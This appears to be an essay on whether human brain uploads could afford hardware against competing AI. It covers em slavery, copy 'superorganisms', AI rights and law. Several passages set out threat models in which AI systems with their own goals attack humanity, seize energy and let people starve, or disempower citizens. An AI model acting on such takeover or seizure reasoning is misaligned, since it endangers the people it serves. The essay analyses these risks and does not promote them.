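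A biology experiment from the 1960s is a small-scale precedent. Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so strands that lost the genes for infection copied faster, and soon most of the strands in the tube were short. *Technology will destroy human nature* uses this result, known as Spiegelman's monster, as an analogy for people who shed traits they no longer need and outcompete those who keep them.

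### What the argument needs

Bostrom's argument has four premises.

- **Variation:** minds differ in how much they keep of enjoyment, consciousness and other things people value.
- **Inheritance:** copies keep those differences. Software copies are exact, so this is the safest premise.
- **Strong selection:** leaner minds get noticeably more hardware, and the competition lasts long enough for this to matter.
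- **No coordination:** nobody prevents the leaner minds from taking over.

The argument's weakest premise, when applied to the uploads in this scenario, is that selection would change them. A full upload costs $14,000 an hour to do work that AI does for $1, so no employer would copy it, even if it needed 10 percent less hardware. Such uploads would be switched off long before selection could change them. The argument fits AI systems and minds that already earn almost enough to cover their costs, such as small distilled emulations.

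How much selection matters also depends on how much of a disadvantage enjoyment is. In a 2017 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey guesses that the instructions for valuing fun would take up a tiny part of a mind, but notes that tiny disadvantages can build up. If keeping those instructions meant 0.1 percent fewer copies in each round of copying, then after 170 rounds the minds that kept enjoyment would still be 84 percent as numerous as those that dropped it. A population can double only about that many times before one mind has become as many minds as there are atoms in the Earth. If minds went on replacing one another for 10,000 rounds, those that kept enjoyment would be outnumbered 22,000 to one.

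McCluskey also distinguishes losing something all at once from losing it gradually. If consciousness disappeared in a single recognisable step, most people would have a selfish reason not to take that step. Moravec's uploads face a harder kind of choice, in which someone gives up a millionth of what they care about in return for twice as much of the rest, and then gets the same offer again.

One objection is that people who own enough capital need not compete for wages. An heir with a secure income, for example, can keep a sense of humour even if no employer would pay for it. Owners who spend their income on running themselves will own less and less compared with those who reinvest it, but they can still live as they like as long as their income keeps up with the rent on their hardware.

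Another objection is that human traits may make ems more productive. Alexander fears that employers would drug and alter ems until they thought only about their work. Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, answers that workers get more done when they take breaks, and that motivation does not seem to be the main reason. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who look after their relationships often do better than those who attend only to the immediate task, and love and sex help people form such relationships. Hanson adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a full-time job as a psychiatrist, is the kind of person an em economy would copy.

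A reader of Hanson's blog thought this would depend on the job. An em answering a help line would work better if insults did not bother it, and an em programmer would not need sexual desire or a wish for glory. Hanson's reply to Alexander is convincing if engineers can make only small changes to a brain, as his book assumes, because the useful and useless parts are hard to separate. The reply is less reassuring about competition from AI that was never human. Although breaks help a person work, an AI that needs none may do the job for less.

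McCluskey is not very worried about a life of constant work, because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy it. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom's book leaves open whether uploads would be happy. Employers would select people who like working, and uploads would escape injuries and other present causes of unhappiness, but it is unclear whether happiness makes anyone work harder.

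### Would poor uploads suffer?

Hanson claims that poor ems "need not suffer physical hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime" or sudden death. They would work most of the time, but they could afford beautiful virtual homes, which cost little compared with running an em's brain. Since nearly all ems would be poor, poverty would not carry the shame it does in a rich country.

On 2026 hardware, uploaded people who were poor would lose time rather than comfort. Simulating a pleasant room would add almost nothing to the rent on the 20,000 chips needed to run a mind, so anyone who could afford to run would probably be comfortable. Someone who could not would be stored and feel nothing during that time, but might miss a child's whole life.

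Caplan asks why an em's owner would not threaten it with hunger and pain. Employers today seldom hurt their workers, because the workers would leave, but an em cannot leave if somebody else controls its hardware. Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour. He thinks the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and doubts that torture would make them more productive in the long run.

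Caplan (2016) thinks fear of death would make uploaded minds, or ems, work harder if they were not free to quit. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under that fear and built a bomb quickly. He argues that slave owners in the past held back from harsher threats partly because they did not know how much their slaves could do. An owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would kill 90 percent of the workforce. With ems, Caplan (2016) suggests, the owner could run a few dozen copies under extreme threats, record what they achieved and demand the same of all the others.

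Caplan (2016) thinks such threats would usually be unnecessary, because owners would copy docile people rather than spend effort frightening rebellious slaves. He expects the public to care about ems roughly as much as it cares about characters in a video game, and he concludes that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that because the first scans would be destructive, the first people scanned would either have to expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He also thinks enslaving ems would bring little profit, since their wages would barely exceed the cost of running them.

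Neither Hanson nor Caplan has much evidence. Hanson says in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he had read dozens of articles on productivity, and none rated robot-like workers or tortured slaves the most productive. But he found no data on docility when he reviewed the history of slavery, so *The Future of Slavery* relies instead on personality research, which links passivity most strongly to neuroticism. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) calls some of the review's statements "simply wrong". Caplan's case rests heavily on one Soviet project.

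McCluskey raised a practical problem in a comment on Caplan's post. If ems ran a thousand times faster than people, a human owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for about three of their years at a time. At about five times human speed, the top speed given in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the gap would be about five of their days.

The cost of hardware protects uploads better. An enslaved upload needs as many chips as a free one, so no owner would profit from forcing it to do work that AI does for a dollar. The uploads in danger would be those with something nobody else had, such as a password or a dead founder's knowledge. Somebody might pay $14,000 an hour to extract that, and could restart the person from the saved copy after each refusal.

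Caplan does not consider his prediction tragic, because he thinks ems would not be conscious. He says they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, while living humans would become fabulously rich. Hanson says he is making no philosophical claim by calling ems people, and that the book would be unreadable otherwise. Caplan replies that Hanson still assumes in the book that ems are conscious, since he writes so little about the lives of biological humans.

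Caplan and Hanson can argue about whether threats would work without settling whether uploads are conscious, because a faithful copy of a person would try to avoid pain whether or not it felt any. Bostrom needs a stronger assumption than either of them, that some minds in the economy are conscious to begin with and could lose consciousness without becoming worse at their jobs. One of Caplan's readers thought that engineers who could emulate a brain would surely know how to remove its self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson answered that nobody knows of any such part that could be removed while the rest kept working.

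Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, the person's consciousness ends at the scan, and switching off the upload harms nobody. Others hold that anything with the right organisation is conscious, in which case a faithful upload is conscious and its owner can hurt it. Even then, it is unclear how much of that organisation an upload could give up to reduce its hardware rent and still be conscious.

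## Could law or cooperation change the outcome?

Law could keep some uploaded people running if a government paid for their hardware or set it aside, but 1 percent of the world's AI chips would support only about 20 of them. Cooperation among copies would make uploads more productive, but not nearly enough to compete with AI, whose copies can also cooperate. Uploaded people who live off their own property would need someone to keep enforcing property rights after AI had taken over most work.

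### Groups of copies

Shulman calls a group of related copies a "superorganism" if its members accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. The simplest way such a group could get ahead is by running only fresh copies of a rested worker. It could also have thousands of copies of one person each learn a job by a different method, test them all, delete all but the best, and start the next round from those. It could do the same with changes to the brain software that imitate drugs or surgery. Most of these changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive.

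Copies could also trust each other more than strangers can. They start with the loyalties of the saved mind they were copied from, and the group can test those loyalties in staged situations before it makes more copies. It then deletes each copy before experience changes its loyalties. Members could therefore keep agreements without courts, including an agreement to limit copying and keep their price high.

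Some people might agree to have one copy of themselves deleted while another lives on. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey did not ask about deleting a copy, which is harder to accept, but a superorganism needs only one willing founder. Someone who is about to become two people and cares equally about both also has a selfish reason to want them to care about each other.

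If uploads were cheap, superorganisms would outbid uploads who looked after themselves, and Shulman expects superorganisms to make up most of an unregulated population. On 2026 hardware they could hardly form, because giving a thousand copies a month of training each would take about 5 billion chip-hours even at the cheapest speed, or $10 billion at $2 per chip-hour. Even if the training made the uploads ten times as productive, they would need 700 chip-hours to do an hour's worth of ordinary expert work, while AI needs about half a chip-hour.

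### Cooperation among AI copies

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares uploads with AI designed from scratch. Both can copy themselves, but uploads might cooperate no better than people do now, in which case copying would mostly lower their wages. Large groups of selfish people struggle to achieve even shared goals, because each member gains by leaving the work to others. A superorganism of uploads would have to find people who will put the group first, or persuade them to, whereas designers could build AI without self-interest.

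They could also leave out boredom. Uploads would have to keep replacing tired members of their group with rested copies, or edit the effects of fatigue out of their simulated brains. An AI built to be easy to modify could pass a new skill to every other copy, but nobody knows how to transfer a skill from one brain to another. Sotala adds that many of these advantages shrink if minds turn out to be hard to understand and change. Today's AI models are hard to understand and change to some extent, though developers can copy a model, or retrain it and copy the result, without understanding how it works.

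OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, produced by about 10,000 agents, is an early example of AI copies working together on a large scale. OpenAI did not have to recruit anyone with an unusual view of personal identity. The same number of uploads would need 200 million chips, five times the world's stock at the end of 2026. One success in mathematics is limited evidence about teamwork in general, because a program could check the proof. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, as copies of one person would.

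### Trade or seizure

Suppose an uploaded person owns the 20,000 chips they run on, worth about $1 billion at New Carlisle's construction cost. An AI company could buy the chips for $900 million or seize them, which would cost it $200 million in damage and lost time. If the courts act, they return the chips and fine the company $2 billion. The figures are invented, but they show that the company's choice depends on how likely the courts are to act.

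| The company's choice | Result if the courts act | Result if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the chips | gains $100 million | gains $100 million |
| Seize the chips | loses $2.2 billion | gains $800 million |
| Leave the owner alone | gains nothing | gains nothing |

If the chance that the courts act is *p*, seizure brings in $800 million − *p* × $3 billion on average. Buying is better when *p* is above 23 percent. An owner who refuses to sell, because selling would stop them running, needs slightly better protection, since seizure is then profitable unless *p* is above 27 percent.

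A single sale gives the company a reason to behave well only once. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a lasting reason. Their model has two players, humanity and AI systems with goals of their own, and each can attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had ignored each other.

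Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed. In their model, each side then gains 3 units from every trade, so after 1,667 trades it has more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Courts can enforce small contracts one at a time, but they argue that a single treaty not to fight would not work, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

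This calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the traders are patient. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, less than an attack is worth. Trade is worth more if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade, or about 20 percent a year for daily trades. Even then, trade keeps the peace only while each side expects the other to keep trading, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't.

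The larger problem for uploads is that they may have no one willing to trade with them. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage would keep human labour valuable, provided human workers don't use up the resource that AI is short of. If AI were short of energy, it would do better to take the power stations and let people "starve in the dark". If it were short of chips, it could profitably hire living people, because they need none. Uploads run on chips, so they fail the condition.

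Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes groups less violent. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these are groups of people who each had something the other wanted. An uploaded person who owns nothing valuable except the hardware they run on is in a much weaker position.

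In an online discussion of Shulman's paper, a commenter called Tyler said its picture of ruthless competition was a relic of the cold war, and that advanced organisms would be much more likely to trade. Shulman replied by citing Hanson's idea of "burning the cosmic commons", in which colonists race across space and those who spend almost everything on spreading faster reach new resources first. They need not attack anyone, but they use up resources that might have supported good lives. Uploads could likewise lose all their hardware through lawful trade, so even if Tyler is right about peace, it might not help them much.

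Shulman also describes a case in which copies might choose war. Each of two powers could destroy the other completely, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would not accept a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism might, because it could restore its members from saved copies once it had built new hardware from captured resources. The contrast is weaker if self-interested uploads also keep archives somewhere safe, since a person restored from last week's copy may feel that they have lost only a week. Either way, replacing the hardware would be slow and expensive.

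### Would property rights hold?

People and AI systems who gain nothing from uploads might still defend uploads' property to protect their own. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that expropriation is unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next. An AI model that expects a better model to replace it would have a reason to protect owners who can no longer compete. Hanson made a related point in 2009, comparing life among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who obey the law. He hoped that robots would keep the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves.

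The danger is that the strong could agree to respect each other's property but not anyone else's. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview, discusses British settlers and Tasmanians. The settlers kept courts and land titles for each other while they took the island from the people who lived there. A building full of chips that only uploads used would be easy to single out. Uploads would be safer if their property were hard to separate from everyone else's, for example if they owned shares in the same funds as AI companies and pension savers.

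Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments would go on protecting people they no longer needed. States have depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and listen to them. AI could replace citizens as the source of all three. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. They also expect AI to put pressure on land, energy and raw materials, because owners will want to direct these to whoever uses them most productively.

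Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway has remained democratic, although it was already a democracy when it found oil. But a government would need uploads even less than it needed living citizens. Uploads could not serve as soldiers without robot bodies, and there would be too few of them to matter in an election.

The first uploads might also have influence through their wealth, since only someone with a fortune of about $10 billion could afford to run all year at human speed. But great wealth does not guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Those landowners kept their legal standing, which uploads might not. Salib and Goldstein note that under current law, an AI system belongs to whoever created it, and the owner may copy, change or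 delete it. A court might treat an upload as the same person who was scanned, or as a program that belongs to the company that made the scan. In the second case the upload could not own chips, so uploads would need the same three rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI.

Giving those rights to AI might prevent a war that would destroy everyone's property, but it would also raise the rent uploads pay for chips. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI invents a vaccine in exchange for computing power that it can use as it likes. AI systems with their own money would bid for chips alongside AI companies.

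### Reserving or taxing hardware

A government could set some hardware aside for uploaded people. One percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 is 400,000 H100-equivalents, which would run 20 uploads at human speed or let about 58,000 take turns at nine hours a year each. Uploads would bid only against each other for the reserved chips, and AI companies would pay slightly more for the rest. At late November 2026 rents, the reserve would cost its owners about $10 billion a year in lost income, or $517 million for each upload running full-time.

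The government would also have to ban subletting. Otherwise, an upload with a right to 20,000 chips could go to sleep and rent them to an AI company for that $517 million, and many would be tempted to do it for a year or two. The reserve would be fairly easy to enforce inside one country, because large data centres are hard to hide and their owners keep records of who rents what.

**A flat tax on chips** would not help uploads compete for work. A tax of $1 per chip-hour would add 50 cents to the cost of an hour of expert work by AI and $7,000 to the cost of the same work by an upload. Chip owners would bear most of the tax at first, because they could not quickly reduce the number of chips and customers would not pay more than before. Later they would build fewer chips, and chip rents would rise.

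Exempting uploads from the tax would help them more. If AI companies will pay $2.95 per chip-hour, including $1 in tax, owners keep $1.95, so an upload could rent the same chip for just over $1.95. A year at human speed would cost about $342 million instead of $517 million. But AI companies would have a reason to pass their programs off as uploads, for instance by attaching a language model to a partial brain model. Tax officials would have to decide how much of a mind must come from a brain scan, a question Hanson and Fox found hard to settle for a bet.

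The government could also spend the money on uploads directly. A tax of one cent per chip-hour on 40 million chips would raise $3.5 billion a year, which would run fewer than seven uploads full-time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise their work, but they warn that the more value is lost by following a rule, the harder companies will try to get round it. They also warn that people who live on state payments lose their economic leverage over the state. An upload could lose everything within the hour if a new government cancelled the payments.

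### Limits on copying

Limiting copies of uploads would protect their wages and savings only if uploads were cheap, but at about $21,000 per hour of experience, few people could afford a second copy of themselves. Limits on AI copies would matter far more, because they would reduce the number of bidders for chips. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce. They fear that AI systems could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude, and that large numbers of cooperating copies might no longer have a reason to keep the peace.

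Inspectors would find AI copies hard to count, since one copy of a model can hold thousands of conversations at once. They could more easily count the chips that AI companies use. Suppose a law limited those companies to half of the existing chips. Few other customers would want the remaining 20 million, so rents might fall almost to the cost of electricity, about 3.5 cents an hour for an H100 at full power. Running at human speed would then cost an upload about $6 million a year, which a fortune of around $120 million would cover indefinitely.

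This would be a far bigger change than any affordable subsidy could bring. Uploads still would not be competitive workers, because an hour of experience would still cost $245 in electricity. The change would also be temporary. Uploads would be running on chips left over after the law halved the industry, and nobody would replace those chips because they would earn only enough to cover their electricity.

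### Making rules hold across borders

A country that gives hardware to uploads has less of it for AI, and may fall behind countries that do not. AI computing capacity grows about 2.6-fold a year, so losing 1 percent of it sets a country back by four days, and losing half sets it back by about nine months. Governments that think they are in a race for military advantage might accept a delay of four days but refuse one of nine months.

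The pressure would be much stronger at the growth rates Shulman considers, with economies doubling every few weeks. If two countries' economies started at the same size, and one doubled every month while rules on copying slowed the other to a doubling every two months, the first would be 64 times as large as the second after a year. Shulman expects the slower country to drop its rules or lose its independence. He also doubts that a government could enforce such rules at home without a police force made up of its own uploads.

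Countries might escape this by agreeing on the same rules, if each could check that the others were keeping them. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams of copies from each side. Each team would run inside a program whose code anyone could read. All members would see the same evidence, and any of them could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would have to be short and public, so that nobody could hide secret information in them. The program would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, erasing what they had learned, so that a country could let them inspect its secret laboratories without worrying that they would later reveal what they saw.

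Ten such inspectors would cost $400,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. AI inspectors would be far cheaper and just as easy to reset, but each side would have to be sure that the other had not trained a hidden loyalty into them. Living inspectors cannot be reset, but countries already use them to check arms treaties, and they might be good enough here because the main task would be counting chips in large buildings.

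If agreements of this kind covered the whole world, they could form what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-making order able to settle major coordination problems. Tyler expected something like a competition authority to stop any one power from growing that large. Shulman replied that an authority able to overcome every local challenger would itself be a singleton.

A singleton could reserve hardware for uploads without fear of foreign competition, and it could limit the pressure on minds to shed human traits. It could also make a bad decision permanent, and uploaded people would have no other country to move their files to. Shulman points out that a police force of identical, regularly reset copies could protect a liberal constitution or keep a dictatorship in power forever.

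### A halt to AI development

A halt to AI development would probably not make hardware cheap by itself. Companies that could not train new models would use their chips to run existing models, and demand for those is growing faster than supply. Existing AI would also keep its cost advantage in the work it could already do. The halt would preserve jobs that AI had not yet learned, but living people could do most of them.

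The 2026 memo sees a different benefit. It argues that uploads could matter for the arrival of advanced AI mainly if the world stopped developing AI and used the time to create copies of trusted people. Without a halt, AI would be too far ahead by the time the first upload ran. The memo then asks how much it would help to spend money on emulation now. Suppose the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, uploads take *T* months to build, and early spending saves Δ months. The spending makes a difference only if the halt collapses in the short period it saved. The chance of that is about

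*V* = *h* × Δ × e^(−*hT*)

*V* is small if the halt is very stable, because uploads arrive in time anyway, or if it is very unstable, because it collapses long before they are ready. *V* is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*). The memo estimates that uploads will take 12 months with the help of advanced AI, and that $100 million of early spending will save 0.3 months. The maximum is therefore 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent, though the memo gives 0.3 percent as a more realistic figure. It also puts the chance that the world would agree on a halt and that uploads would be useful during it, both together, at only about 1 percent.

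The result is low mainly because a head start of 0.3 months is short. The length of the halt matters much more. At *h* = 1/12, the halt has a 37 percent chance of lasting the full 12 months. For a 90 percent chance, *h* would have to be below 0.9 percent a month, which means a halt of nine and a half years on average.

A halt is also hard to time. Twelve months is enough only if AI can already work out the rules that neurons follow, and by then it may also be dangerous. If governments halted AI development earlier, people would have to do more of the research themselves. If that took 20 years, even a halt that lasted ten years on average would be long enough only 14 percent of the time.

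### Whose claim to the hardware is stronger?

These rules assume that uploaded people deserve special help. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds that might have stronger claims to resources than humans do. They call a mind a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being than a human could from the same resources. It might run faster, need fewer resources to live or feel more intense pleasure. They argue that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, there would be a powerful case for favouring the digital minds when energy was scarce.

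On 2026 hardware, an upload is close to the opposite of a super-beneficiary, because the $21,000 that pays for an hour of its experience would support a living person for months. The chips for one upload could also run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. If those copies can have experiences that matter morally, together they would have a stronger claim to the chips than the upload, even if each counted for only a thousandth of a person. But nobody knows whether today's models have any experiences. A rule that gave hardware to whoever claimed to enjoy it most would also be easy to exploit.

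Treating humans and digital minds equally would not solve the problem. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income for everyone, including digital minds. If digital minds could copy themselves freely, the fund would soon run out, or each payment would shrink below what a human needs to live. If uploads stayed as expensive as they are now, the payment would be too small for them instead, since $1,000 a month would buy an uploaded person less than three minutes of experience. A fund that tried to provide the most life for its money would therefore give uploads nothing.

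Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging limits on digital minds by asking what limits we would accept for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict it, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to post a bond large enough to support the child. People who could duplicate themselves might have to share one vote among all their copies. By this test, similar rules could be fair to uploads and AI.

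Giving uploads less than living people is harder to justify. Shulman and Bostrom adopt the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They allow that a digital mind very unlike ours might deserve different treatment, but that exception would not cover a faithful copy of a person. They also mention that societies spend heavily to protect some groups, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Such protection usually has a limit, though, and health services already refuse treatments that cost far less than $517 million for a year of life.

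A compromise might satisfy most of these claims if there were enough to share. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 percent and super-beneficiaries the rest. They think the last option could be over 90 percent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would create enormous wealth. To make the arrangement last, they suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it, but they ask whether it is fair to design minds to agree with it.

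A 0.01 percent share of the world's 40 million AI chips would not yet be enough to run an upload, because it comes to 4,000 chips, a fifth of what one upload needs. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the same share would support one upload in under two years and a thousand in about nine.
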